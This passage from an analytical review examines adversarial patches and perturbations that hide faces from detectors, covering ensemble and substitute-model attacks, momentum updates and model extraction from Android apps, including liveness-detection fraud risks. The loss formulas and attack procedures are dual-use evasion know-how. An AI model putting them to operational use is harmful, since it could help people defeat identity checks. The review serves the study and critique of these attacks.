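| Noise, not optimised | 54.9% | 41.5% | 17.6% |
| Noise, optimised with Patch-IoU | 2.7% | 3.7% | 1.8% |

On the Easy subset, a patch of noise that was not designed to fool SLN lowered its recall from 73.4% to 54.9%, a loss of a quarter of its detections. Pictures of a parachute, a lemon, a bottle and a banana had almost the same effect, with recall between 51.8% and 55.2%. This suggests that the loss came from covering part of the face, and that the image on the patch made little difference as long as it was not a face. Covering had a larger effect on faces that were already hard to find. On the Hard subset, SLN lost over a third of its detections with the noise patch.

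With the optimised patch, SLN missed 97.3% of the Easy faces. Without the controls, this figure would overstate the pattern's effect, because SLN missed 26.6% with no patch and covering the face with noise added another 18.5 percentage points. Optimisation accounts for the remaining 52.2 points, which is still the largest part.

These figures also depend on the high threshold of 0.99, which Yang and colleagues chose so that SLN would rarely report something that was not a face. The table therefore doesn't show how often the patch would have hidden a face in an app with a much lower threshold, such as Google's default.

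### Why the patches came to look like faces

As the calculation went on, the patterns came to resemble a human face, whether Yang and colleagues started from noise, ordinary pictures or photographs of faces. The same thing happened with smaller patches, at other positions on the face, and with three other types of detector.

SLN often detected these patches as faces and scored them higher than the real faces. On the Easy subset, only 2.7% of the boxes above the threshold contained a real face. A phone camera that behaved this way could still draw a square around the patch on the wearer. If success means that the detector reports no face at all, many of the faces that Patch-IoU "hid" would count as failures.

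Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of anchors. Patch-IoU lowers the scores of boxes that fit the real face but not those of boxes around the patch, so the patch itself can come to look like a face.

That explains why a face-like patch could appear, but not why it would help to hide the real face. SLN's training may explain this. The detector learned to treat an anchor as background if it overlapped a marked face by less than 0.4. The patch covers a quarter of the real face's box, so the overlap between the two boxes is 0.25. A large box with a small face in it may therefore resemble the many examples that SLN learned to reject. This is an inference from the training rule, but one of the controls fits it. When Yang and colleagues pasted on unoptimised photographs of faces, recall on the Easy subset fell to between 30.2% and 39.5%, well below the figures for fruit and bottles.

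### Patches that are not detected as faces

Yang and colleagues then changed which anchors the calculation includes, to lower the patch's own score as well. Their first variant, Patch-Score, includes every anchor with a score above 0.5, wherever it lies. This covers boxes around the patch, but it can also include boxes that have little to do with the face or the patch.

Patch-Score-Focal gives more weight to the anchors that most need lowering:

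L(P) = −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> S<sub>i</sub><sup>γ</sup> log S<sub>i</sub>

With γ = 2, an anchor with a score of 0.95 gets a weight of about 0.90, and one with 0.55 gets about 0.30. Patch-Combination includes an anchor only if its score is above 0.5 and it overlaps the real face or the patch by more than 0.3.

These are the results on the Easy subset at the same threshold of 0.99. Precision is the share of reported boxes that held a real face.

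| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 99.0% | 73.4% |
| Patch-IoU | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Patch-Score | 98.5% | 25.5% |
| Patch-Score-Focal | 98.4% | 23.1% |
| Patch-Combination | 98.2% | 20.6% |

The three variants almost eliminated the false faces, but they hid fewer real ones. Even with the best of them, SLN found 20.6% of the faces. That figure is more relevant than 2.7% to someone who wants the detector to report nothing. It is 34 points lower than the recall with unoptimised noise, so the pattern still did much more than cover skin.

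Average precision, the usual summary score for detectors, would have been misleading here because it depends on whether real faces rank above background regions. A patch can succeed by lowering the score of every real face, but average precision stays the same if that ranking doesn't change. Average precision also falls when the detector reports the patch as a face, even though the attack has failed. Yang and colleagues therefore also combined precision and recall across a range of thresholds, giving recall most of the weight. On that measure, Patch-Combination lowered SLN's result from 11.42 to 7.10, slightly further than the other two variants.

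### Transfer between detectors

Yang and colleagues tested whether a patch works on a detector it was not computed for. They computed Patch-IoU patches on three other detector designs and tested them on SLN. They had trained all the detectors themselves, in the same way. On the Easy subset, SLN found 29.9% of faces when the patch was computed on SSD, 28.7% when it was computed on RetinaNet and 3.8% when it was computed on Faster R-CNN.

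The Faster R-CNN result is close to the 2.7% from a patch computed on SLN itself, but the two detectors were not independent. Yang and colleagues used SLN as the stage of Faster R-CNN that proposes possible faces. The patch was therefore computed using a version of the target's own design, which an attacker on a commercial app would not have.

The patches computed on SSD and RetinaNet give a better idea of transferability. They lowered recall to about 29%, from 54.9% with the unoptimised noise patch, which is about half the reduction achieved by optimising on SLN itself. But one of the ordinary face photographs lowered recall to 30.2%, so much of the transferred patches' effect may have come from looking like a face. Later researchers tried to improve transfer by computing one pattern on an ensemble of detectors.

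### From image files to the physical scene

Yang and colleagues tested their patches only on image files. Software placed each patch flat and upright on the face, at a fixed size relative to it, and no printer or camera changed the pattern. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues tested printed patches on video, but their patterns worked poorly on new people. Neither experiment tested a printed patch designed to work on everyone.

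A third white-box method from 2019, presented by Li, Yang and colleagues in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, was not meant for printing. It was intended to protect people from deepfakes, synthetic videos that put one person's face on another's body. Deepfake software needs many pictures of the victim's face, which a detector collects and cuts out automatically. Li and colleagues computed a faint pattern for each photograph, too weak for people to notice, that made detectors miss real faces and report false ones. The false faces were useful to them because they would spoil the collection of training pictures, whereas Yang and colleagues treated false faces as a fault to remove.

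The faint patterns can cover the whole photograph, and each one fits only the image it was made for. Like the filters tested on Facebook, the method can't protect a person from a stranger's camera. Li and colleagues also extended it to detectors they could not inspect. They reasoned that most face detectors of the time were built on one of two standard networks, VGG or ResNet, so a weakness in one detector would probably appear in others built on the same network. That reasoning is weaker for a detector built on a different network.

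In 2025, Ma and colleagues photographed each wearer at several distances and angles, in bright and dim light, and optimised the pattern over those photographs. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues had done something similar with head positions, but over a narrower range of conditions.

Biton and colleagues replaced the printed sticker with a projector. It casts a pattern onto the object, a camera photographs the result, and the program updates the pattern and repeats the process. Every step therefore includes real light and camera noise, and there is no printing to distort the colours. The researchers used this method to hide objects such as a cup, and also tried it outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign. It worked better on light-coloured surfaces and with a stronger projector. The method assumes that the object stays still and has a suitable surface to project on, and the researchers did not test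 it on faces.

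## The 2021 attack with an ensemble of open detectors

In *Disappeared Face*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2021) tried to hide faces from commercial software by looking for a weakness that several open detectors shared, hoping that the commercial detectors, which they could not inspect, would share it too. They report in the abstract that they hid faces from phone cameras, mobile payment software and selfie-beauty apps.

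A list of products that missed a face doesn't show how often they missed it. Ma and colleagues write that the success rate of the 2021 attack remained low because patterns transferred poorly from the public model to the target. Two of them, Duohe Ma and Kai Chen, also co-wrote *Disappeared Face*, so they knew the earlier work well. But they were also presenting a new method, and a low success rate for the earlier attack makes the new one look better.

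Ma and colleagues compared the two attacks on Light-DSFD and Yoloface, two open detectors treated as black boxes. They took 200 photographs at each of three distances, and the new patches consistently hid the face more often. This comparison did not repeat the tests on commercial software. Both accounts can be true if the 2021 patch hid some faces from the commercial products but failed on most attempts.

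### One pattern, several models

Attacks on an ensemble have a common form, whatever models the attacker picks. Suppose the attacker has K open detectors. Each detector k has a loss ℓ<sub>k</sub>, which is high when the detector is confident that it has found the face, and a weight w<sub>k</sub>. The weights add up to 1. The attacker looks for the pattern p that minimises

L(p) = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> E<sub>t∼T</sub>[ℓ<sub>k</sub>(t(p))]

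Here t(p) is again a photograph of the face with the patch under conditions t, and E is the expectation over transformation, the average over many conditions. In practice, the program averages over a limited number of photographs. With three detectors and eight photographs, it computes 24 losses in every round.

The gradient of this sum is the weighted sum of the detectors' gradients. Suppose making one pixel slightly lighter would raise the first detector's loss by 6 units and the second's by 2, but lower the third's by 3. With equal weights, the average change is (6 + 2 − 3) / 3, about 1.7, so the program makes the pixel darker. This helps against the first two detectors and slightly hurts against the third. A detector whose loss changes steeply can dominate the sum, as the first does here, and the attacker can adjust the weights to correct for this.

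### Averages can hide a detector that still works

A low average score does not guarantee that every detector misses the face. Suppose three detectors each report a face when its score reaches 0.5. Pattern A lowers their scores to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and pattern B lowers all three to 0.45. A has the lower average, 0.40 against 0.45, but the third detector still finds the face, whereas all three miss it with B. An attacker who minimises the highest score instead of the average would choose B.

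The result also depends on what the attacker averages. A network first computes a raw number, the logit, and a final function then squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1. A score s corresponds to the logit ln[s / (1 − s)]. The attacker could average the scores, the logits or a loss such as −ln(1 − s), which rises steeply as the score approaches 1. For the two patterns, the results are:

| Quantity to minimise | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern chosen |
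|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.40 | 0.45 | A |
| Average logit | −0.46 | −0.20 | A |
| Average of −ln(1 − s) | 0.69 | 0.60 | B |
| Highest score | 0.80 | 0.45 | B |

When the attacker averages scores or logits, the low values from the two detectors that A fools offset the high value from the one it doesn't. The loss is 0.22 for a score of 0.2 but 1.61 for a score of 0.8, so it penalises A heavily for the third detector's high score. Averaging this loss therefore has some of the effect of minimising the highest score.

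A can be safer than B in some respects. If printing raised every score by 0.1, A would still hide the face from two detectors, while B would hide it from none. Minimising the highest score also makes the calculation less steady, because each round uses only the detector that currently gives that score. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a set of robustness tests for face recognition, applies a similar rule to faces instead of models. To compute one pattern for a group of people, each round focuses on the face that the pattern disturbs least.

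Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, compared ways of combining models. They worked mainly on image classifiers and wanted the target to give a particular wrong label, y. They tried three quantities to minimise:

probabilities: −log Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(y)

logits: ℓ(Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> z<sub>k</sub>, y)

losses: Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> ℓ(z<sub>k</sub>, y)

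P<sub>k</sub>(y) is the probability that model k gives to the wrong label, and z<sub>k</sub> is its list of logits. In a test with 20 surrogates, 100 images and one target, combining losses worked at least as well as the other two methods. Cai and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found logits best, and Tong and colleagues combined logits.

Detectors of different designs produce different sets of candidate boxes, so an attacker can't simply average their scores box by box. The attacker can instead reduce each detector's candidates to a single loss and add the losses.

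### The momentum update

Once the attacker has a combined loss, they need a rule for changing the pixels. Ma and colleagues used the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM, in 2025. It keeps a running record g of past gradients, which starts at zero. In round r, the program computes the gradient of the loss and divides it by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This puts all rounds on the same scale, so that one with unusually large gradients can't swamp the record. The program then adds the result to a reduced copy of the record:

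g<sub>r+1</sub> = μ g<sub>r</sub> + ∇L(p<sub>r</sub>) / ‖∇L(p<sub>r</sub>)‖<sub>1</sub>

The factor μ sets how much of the old record remains. Finally, the program changes every pixel by the same small step α, and only the sign of the record determines the direction:

p<sub>r+1</sub> = clip[p<sub>r</sub> − α sign(g<sub>r+1</sub>)]

The minus sign lowers the loss, and "clip" keeps each pixel between black and white.

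Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is 4, −3 and 4 in three successive rounds, in units of one ten-thousandth, and μ is 0.9. The record is 4 after the first round, 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 after the second, and 0.9 × 0.6 + 4 = 4.54 after the third. It stays positive, so the pixel gets darker in all three rounds. Without momentum, the pixel would get darker, then lighter, then darker, and end one step darker than it started.

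Tong and colleagues say that momentum steadies the direction of the changes and helps the calculation avoid poor local solutions. A direction that persists over many rounds may also depend less on quirks of the surrogate, which would make the pattern more likely to transfer to other detectors.

### Why a shared weakness might transfer

Cai et al. and Tong et al. both say they use an ensemble because an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. That is plausible for face detectors, because they all have to respond to similar features, such as the shading around the eyes and nose. Many also share training photographs or the standard network that developers built them on.

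*FACESEC* allows a comparison of two of these factors, though it studied face recognition and only simulated the patterns. Tong and colleagues computed stickers for the cheeks and forehead and tested them on five recognition models, each trained to tell 100 people apart. When the surrogate had the target's architecture but different training photographs, the stickers fooled the target in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. When the surrogate was an ensemble of the four other architectures, trained on the target's own photographs, the stickers succeeded in at most 6% of cases.

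Matching the target's architecture therefore seemed to matter much more than matching its training data. But part of that advantage may have come from shared starting weights. Tong and colleagues started each model from a public, pre-trained version of its architecture, so a surrogate with the same architecture as its target probably also began with the same weights. A commercial product built on an open model would have a similar link to a surrogate built on that model, but an outsider usually can't tell whether a company has used one.

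The same reasoning explains why similar surrogates may add little. In a simplified model, each surrogate's gradient has one part that it shares with all face detectors and another that is peculiar to it. Averaging K surrogates leaves the shared part unchanged and reduces the variance of the peculiar part to this fraction of its original size:

[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Here ρ is the correlation between the peculiar parts of any two surrogates. With four surrogates, the fraction is 25% if ρ is 0. If the surrogates are closely related, with a ρ of 0.8, the fraction is 85%, and adding a fifth lowers it only to 84%, so five such models give the attacker little more information than one.

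Ma and colleagues base their attack on attention maps, image-sized maps of how much each region contributed to a model's score, rather than on gradients. They argue that gradients follow the boundaries of particular models, and that gradient-based attacks often disturb parts of the image that people consider irrelevant. They still averaged the attention maps over an ensemble, which suggests they did not expect one model to be enough.

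### What additional surrogates add against detectors

The most relevant evidence for the 2021 attack comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested printed patches against face detectors to measure the effect of ensemble size. They began with MTCNN as the only surrogate, then added PyramidBox and finally FaceBoxes. At 60 centimetres, they reported an improvement of 40% from adding PyramidBox and 12% from adding FaceBoxes.

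The smaller second gain does not prove that more surrogates would help little, because the attack's success rate at that distance was already close to 100% with three, which left little room for improvement. FaceBoxes is also more similar to PyramidBox than PyramidBox is to MTCNN, since both find faces in a single pass while MTCNN uses three networks in a row. Adding the surrogates in a different order might have given different gains.

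Ma and colleagues also tried random combinations of surrogates and found that, for a given number of surrogates, the choice of models made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that similar surrogates add little, unless the candidate models all differed from one another about equally.

Cai and colleagues found a comparable pattern with object detectors. They tried to make three detectors miss stop signs in 100 photographs, using up to five surrogates of other designs. Their attack queries the target up to 50 times per photograph. The table gives the share of stop signs that the target missed, with the average number of queries in brackets.

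| Surrogates | RetinaNet | RepPoints | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% (8.5) | 86% (8.0) | 74% (8.5) |
| 3 | 100% (3.9) | 99% (2.8) | 95% (5.4) |
| 4 | 100% (2.2) | 98% (2.2) | 97% (2.1) |
| 5 | 100% (2.0) | 99% (2.1) | 99% (2.1) |

Here, too, adding the third surrogate helped a great deal and adding the fifth hardly helped at all. The fourth, DETR, made little difference to the success rate but reduced the number of queries, most of all when the target was Deformable DETR, which was developed from DETR.

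These detectors look for objects, not faces, and the attack changed the image file. It could alter every pixel in the photograph by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, whereas a patch can alter only the area it covers. The figures therefore show that using several surrogates can help against a hidden detector, but they can't be used to predict how well a printed patch would work.

### Searching for better weights with a few queries

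In that experiment, Cai and colleagues used the target's answers to their queries to adjust the weights w<sub>k</sub> and so decide which surrogates should get more weight. Most ensemble attacks give every surrogate the same weight, although some surrogates resemble the target more than others.

Their program starts with equal weights, computes an altered image and submits it to the target. If the attack fails, the program picks one surrogate and makes two new sets of weights, one with that surrogate's weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. It rescales each set to add up to 1. With three surrogates, raising the first weight by 0.1 gives about 0.39, 0.30 and 0.30, while lowering it by 0.1 gives about 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37. The program computes an image for each set, submits both, and keeps the one that lowers the target's score further. Then it moves on to the next surrogate.

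With five surrogates, adjusting every weight once takes ten queries, while estimating a gradient pixel by pixel takes 20,000 queries for a single step on a 100 × 100 greyscale patch.

The search made a large difference when the ensemble was small. With two surrogates, RetinaNet missed 27% of the stop signs when the weights were equal and 81% after the search. On VGG-19, an image classifier, 20 surrogates with equal weights produced the intended wrong label for 54% of images, and up to 50 queries raised that to 96%. So even a large and varied ensemble often failed on the first attempt, before the attacker had feedback from the target.

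Cai and colleagues also tested Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels the contents of pictures. Their method changed the top label in 91 of 100 pictures, using an average of 2.9 queries. The service was a genuine black-box target, but the task was again classification. They show a few pictures that also fooled Google's object detection service, but don't give a success rate.

The search needs scores from the target, but a phone's camera app shows only whether it has found a face. For targets that return only a label, Cai and colleagues ran the search on a stand-in model, saved the image from each step, and tried those images in order on the real target. Five of six classifiers gave the intended wrong label for almost every picture. The sixth, a vision transformer, did so for 18% of pictures at first and 63% by the end. Its architecture differs from most of the surrogates',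 which fits the view that surrogates work better when they resemble the target. All of these attacks used image files, and a physical version would require a new print for every query.

### Patches on faces have transferred less well than faint noise

*FACESEC* shows how much the benefit of an ensemble depends on the kind of change. Tong and colleagues simulated four kinds: faint noise over the whole image, a patterned eyeglass frame, stickers, and a face mask with a grid of coloured squares. For each, they compared an ensemble of four surrogates with the best single surrogate, with and without momentum. The surrogates were trained on the same photographs as the target.

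The table averages the results over the five recognition models, with 100 test photographs for each. An attack succeeds if the model fails to identify the person correctly.

| Change to the image | One surrogate | One, with momentum | Four surrogates | Four, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 32% | 43% | 72% | 79% |
| Eyeglass frame | 7% | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| Stickers | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
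| Face mask | 23% | 33% | 30% | 36% |

The ensemble more than doubled the success rate of faint noise but barely helped the stickers, which are the closest of the four attacks to a patch on the cheek. The stickers succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases when Tong and colleagues computed them with full knowledge of the target, but they transferred poorly to another model. For the face mask, momentum helped slightly more than the additional surrogates did.

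The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of an ensemble, because the single surrogate in the table is the best of four for each target, and an attacker could not identify it without testing the target. An attacker who chose a surrogate blindly would usually do worse.

The low success rates for stickers also don't hold for every recognition system. The models in the table choose among 100 known people. Other systems compare two feature vectors to decide whether they belong to the same person. Stickers made without knowledge of the target succeeded against two of these systems in 56% and 13% of cases. None of these figures measures detection. A recognition model distinguishes one face from another, while a detector distinguishes faces from everything else, so a pattern that disrupts recognition may have no effect on detection.

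Stickers may transfer poorly because their patterns overfit, exploiting details of the surrogates that the target doesn't share. A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so it has more room to overfit than faint noise does. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition* supports this explanation. In its experiments, transfer depended on the starting pattern and got worse when the pixel changes were large. The remedy was to allow only patterns that a generative model trained on photographs of faces could produce. Surrogates and targets responded much more similarly to these face-like patterns.

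That remedy could backfire against a detector, which may report a face-like patch as a face, as happened with Yang and colleagues' first patches.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, restricted the pattern more simply, by describing it with only a few settings for colour, shape and angle. This leaves less room for the pattern to fit the quirks of one model. They chose patterns that caused errors across several recognition models, and report that these considerably weakened every model they tested in simulation. They describe their results with real people as promising. This is again an attack on recognition, not detection.

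### Attacking several stages of one detector

More surrogates are not the only possible route to better transfer. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, wrote their loss for a single detector and directed it at several parts of the detection process. Their printed patches are meant to hide whole people. The loss has four terms:

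L = λ<sub>1</sub>L<sub>score</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>L<sub>box</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub>L<sub>overlap</sub> + λ<sub>4</sub>L<sub>colour</sub>

The first term is the average confidence of the boxes the detector labels as a person. The second is high when confident boxes fit the real person closely, and the third is high when confident boxes overlap one another. The fourth keeps the patch smooth and its colours within a range that prints well. The λs set each term's weight.

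Yan and colleagues argue that attacking the scores alone fails because the detector can still place its boxes correctly and non-maximum suppression can still recover a valid detection. But if every score falls below the confidence threshold, the detector reports nobody, however well its boxes fit. Non-maximum suppression also always keeps the highest-scoring box, so disrupting that step can't on its own make the detector miss a person.

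The extra terms could still help, because both multiply the overlap by the confidence scores. The program can therefore reduce them by lowering those scores, especially for the boxes that fit the person best. The terms can also push a box away from the person. A benchmark that requires boxes to fit closely would then count this as a miss, although someone looking at the screen would still see a box nearby.

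Yan and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods across several pedestrian detectors. Unlike the sticker and camouflage results, this one concerns detection, but a person's whole body gives a detector much more information than a face does and has more room for a patch.

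## Substitute models trained on the answers of Android apps

Open detectors are useful surrogates only if they happen to resemble the hidden target. An attacker who can query the target can instead train a substitute model to copy its answers, then compute the attack on the substitute. *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2021) does this with ten Android apps from Google Play. The apps classify images, so the study does not test face detection, but it shows how well a trained copy can stand in for a model inside a commercial app.

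The researchers added a component to each app that passed pictures directly to the model and recorded its answers, but they did not read or change the model itself. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the app that they can modify. Other users of the same version will normally have the same model, so a picture that fools the attacker's copy should fool theirs too.

### Copying the answers

Cao and colleagues first worked out what each app identifies and collected suitable pictures. They used public collections for eight of the apps and downloaded pictures from Google Images for the other two, which identify plants and actors.

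They ran the pictures through the app's model and kept only the label with the highest score. If y<sub>i</sub> is the app's label for picture x<sub>i</sub>, training adjusts the substitute's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log P<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)

where n is the number of pictures and P<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the substitute gives to the app's label. The loss falls as the substitute agrees more closely with the app. The app's answer counts as correct even when it is wrong. If the app calls a tulip a rose, a good substitute will do the same.

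The researchers used four fifths of the pictures for training and kept the rest for the attack. They altered those with MI-FGSM, the momentum method, using gradients from the substitute, and then gave them to the app's own model. In the main test, each pixel could change by up to 12 brightness levels out of 255.

### What makes a good substitute

Cao and colleagues tried 16 network designs as substitutes for the model in Fresh Fruits, an app that identifies rotten fruit. The table shows how often the altered pictures fooled the app.

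| Type of substitute | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Small networks, including MobileNetV2 | 29.4% |
| ResNet | 35.3% |
| DenseNet | 37.8% |
| VGG | 51.4% |

The researchers conclude that more complex networks imitate the target better. The VGG networks have three to four times as many weights as the ResNets and DenseNets, but they also differ in design, so the test can't show that size is the reason.

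Attacks built on small networks fooled Fresh Fruits at most 32.9% of the time, which is surprising because the app's own model was probably a small network. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, examined the same ten apps and found that all their models derived from two versions of MobileNet. In Tong and colleagues' tests on face recognition, though, attacks usually worked much better when the substitute had the target's architecture.

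Training on 687 pictures brought the substitute for a flower app to 86% accuracy, and more pictures improved it little. When the substitute wasn't trained on the app's answers at all, the attack was two to four times less successful.

The kind of pictures an attacker uses may matter more than the number. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024), a study of model copying, found that access to data like the target's own had more influence than how the attacker chose queries. Cao and colleagues probably benefited from this. For example, they used pictures from the public ImageNet collection to copy Image Checker, an app based on that same collection. They recommend that developers train on private data to make copying harder.

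### What the 66.60% measures

The researchers counted only pictures that the app had classified correctly before the change. If T is the number of those pictures and Q the number that the app then got wrong, the success rate is

p = Q / T

In one test on Fresh Fruits, with changes of up to 20 brightness levels, the app misclassified 1,899 of 2,657 pictures, or 71.47%. In the main test, the success rate averaged 66.60% over the ten apps and ranged from 34.98% to 91.10%. Any wrong label counted as a success.

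Only one of the ten apps, the video app iQIYI, had a task involving faces. It identifies actors, so an attack succeeded if the app gave the wrong name. No test measured whether a model would miss a face.

None of the attacks went through a camera either. The altered pictures went to the models as files, and the changes could cover every pixel. Changes of 12 levels would probably not survive printing, which can shift brightness by more than that. The 66.60% therefore doesn't show how often a printed patch would work.

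Cao and colleagues also report that their method outperformed ModelAttacker, Huang and colleagues' earlier method, by 27.63%, but they don't say whether they mean percentage points. ModelAttacker needs the app's model file. It finds the most similar public model and computes altered pictures on that.

Percentage points fit the other figures best. The new method did better on eight apps, by an average of 36.79, and worse on two. To bring the average over all ten down to 27.63, it must have trailed by about 9 on each of those two:

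(8 × 36.79 − 2 × 9.01) / 10 = 27.63

The gain is probably in percentage points, which would make ModelAttacker's average about 39%. Huang and colleagues had reported 39% and 40% for their two most successful algorithms on these apps. A relative gain would make the average about 52%, well above anything they reported. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Cao and colleagues reran ModelAttacker with their own settings.

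The gain required training the substitute on hundreds or thousands of the app's answers, whereas ModelAttacker needs none to compute its pictures.

### Substitutes compared with open detectors

Training a substitute takes many queries, unlike an attack on open detectors. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can compute any number of patterns without further queries. A later study of Android apps, *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022), allowed up to 100,000 queries for training a substitute. Its black-box attacks took 69 minutes per model on average, compared with about 10 for white-box attacks.

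The quality of the substitute also depends on how much information each answer carries. A label chosen from 1,000 equally likely categories carries log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), or about 10, bits, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. A detector that finds 99% of faces returns "yes" for nearly every portrait, so most of its answers would be of little use for training a substitute. The position of the box around the face would add some information if the app revealed it.

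*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that developers can use against this kind of learning, which look for unusual patterns of queries or distort the answers. One of these lowered the accuracy of substitutes by up to 65%, while the protected model lost 1% to 2%. Neither defence affects an attacker who works only with open detectors, because that attacker never queries the app.

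The extra work gives the attacker a model fitted to one target. This could help if the target differs from every public detector, but the model may stop fitting when the developer updates the app. A pattern computed on several open detectors is less specific and might work on more than one product.

Cao and colleagues did not compare their substitutes with an ensemble. Their closest test was a "blind attack", which used a public model chosen at random and failed completely on five of the ten apps. This test probably understates how well open face detectors would do, because they perform the same task as the target and a randomly chosen model may not.

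### How closed the models inside apps are

An app that runs its model on the phone has to store it there, where the phone's owner may be able to read it. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 with models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all. Encryption was less common among such apps on Google Play (26%) than on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant (66%).

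Encryption often failed to keep the model secret, because the app must decrypt the model to use it. Sun and colleagues selected 82 apps with protected models and got the model to run in 29. They recovered the model from 18 of those 29, which is 62%, though they report 66%. Many of the other apps couldn't be tested because they required a local phone number or bank account, so the sample doesn't give a reliable rate for protected apps in general.

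Developers often buy the same model from a supplier, and Sun and colleagues found these 18 recovered models in 347 apps. They also found one encrypted face detection model in 77 apps. Anyone who obtained it from one app could design a white-box attack that would apply to all 77.

The share of models without protection depends on whether one counts distinct models or every copy. Deng and colleagues collected 62,583 apps between May 2020 and October 2021 and found 960 copies of 245 distinct models. Of the distinct models, 72% had no protection, 24% had some, and 3% used a company's private format. But many apps used the same private-format models, which made up 238 of the 960 copies, or 25%.

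Most of those copies came from SenseTime and Megvii, two companies that sell face recognition software. A face model in a commercial app may therefore be harder to read than the average model on a phone, but it is not necessarily secure. Of the 18 models that Sun and colleagues recovered, 11 used SenseTime's framework.

An attacker who can read a model may still lack what they need for a white-box attack. Models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones, lacked the operations that Deng and colleagues needed to compute gradients. Many phone models are also quantised: they store their weights as less precise numbers to save space. Attacks on quantised models succeeded 5–10% less often than on the full versions.

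Existing attack methods could directly defeat only 16 of the 245 models, or 6.5%. After Deng and colleagues worked out what input each model took and what its outputs meant, the number rose to 116, or 47.4%. They counted a model as defeated only if an attack fooled it on at least 80% of the sample pictures. This is stricter than Cao and colleagues' average, since an app fooled by 66.60% of altered pictures would not count as defeated.

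### When a hidden model is a public one

A developer can also reveal a model's design by building it from a public one. Huang and colleagues extracted 267 TensorFlow Lite models from Google Play apps. Of these, 182 were identical and came from Mobile Vision, Google's package of image-analysis tools. Half of the other 85 were more than 80% similar in structure to a model in Google's public library. The researchers also found identical face detectors in two apps.

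An open detector may therefore closely resemble the target. Huang and colleagues fooled apps in 23% of cases with pictures altered using the public model most similar to the app's own, compared with 7% using a public model chosen at random. These figures are averages over 11 attack algorithms, with only ten pictures per app.

The attack worked more often when the app's model was closer to the public one, with a correlation of 0.93. However, the two apps whose models were closest were also the easiest to fool with a random public model, so similarity may explain only part of the attack's high success rates on them.

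### Consequences and newer figures

Sun and colleagues worry mainly about fraud. They found liveness detection in 872 apps, and more than 100 banking and loan apps with on-device models. Someone who could study these models might find it easier to pass as another person and borrow money in that person's name. An attacker who wants to stay undetected would find the face detector more useful.

The researchers contacted 12 major companies whose models they had recovered or found unprotected, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect their models.

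More recent work suggests that models remain accessible, though protection varies. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, reports that the automated tool DeMistify extracted and reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%). But when *THEMIS* (2025), a study of how to mark models so that their owners can identify stolen copies, tried an existing recovery method on several apps with encrypted models, the method failed on nearly half of the models.

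These newer figures measure how well particular tools work, so they can't be compared with the 41% of apps that had no encryption. *NeuroDeX* (2025), which studies the recovery of models from compiled programs, still cites Sun and colleagues' figures for how common protection is. The surveys by Sun and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues covered apps from app stores, so they don't show how well manufacturers protect the detectors in a phone's built-in camera.

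Nayan and colleagues discuss running the model in a secure part of the phone's processor, which other software cannot read. This part is usually slow, and its memory is limited, so large models may not fit. Size should be less of a problem for face detectors, since one that Sun and colleagues recovered took up only 60 kilobytes. But secure hardware would not stop an attacker from training a substitute on the app's answers, because the app still has to give them.

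## The 2025 attack computed from the attention maps of three detectors

Like the 2021 attack, Ma and colleagues' 2025 attack uses open detectors as surrogates, so it needs no queries to the target. Earlier methods for designing printed patches minimised the face score directly. The new method, Expectation over Attention, instead tries to even out the detector's attention map so that the face no longer stands out.

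The name Expectation over Attention resembles "expectation over transformation" because both methods average over photographs taken under varied conditions. Expectation over Attention also combines the attention maps of several detectors.

### Photographs with the pattern pasted in

Ma and colleagues first photographed testers with a printed checkerboard on each cheek. They varied the distance (30, 60 or 90 centimetres), the angle (three positions) and the light (bright or dim). They used only eight photographs per tester, so they can't have covered all 18 combinations. They found that using more photographs improved the attack little and made processing take much longer.

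The researchers marked nine points by hand on each checkerboard in each photograph. The program uses these points to paste the current pattern onto the cheeks. The pattern starts out black and changes every round, for at least 2,000 rounds.

An overview in the paper describes attaching the newest patches to the tester's face and taking new photographs in every round. The detailed steps instead describe pasting the patches into images digitally. The timing supports the detailed steps, because the whole calculation takes about 15 minutes, or less than half a second per round, which is too short to print new patches.

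Pasting makes the calculation practical, but a pasted pattern is cleaner than a printed one. The photographs capture real changes in pose and light, but not the effects of printing on the pattern. The paper describes no step that blurs or darkens the pattern to imitate printing, although *We Can Always Catch You* used one.

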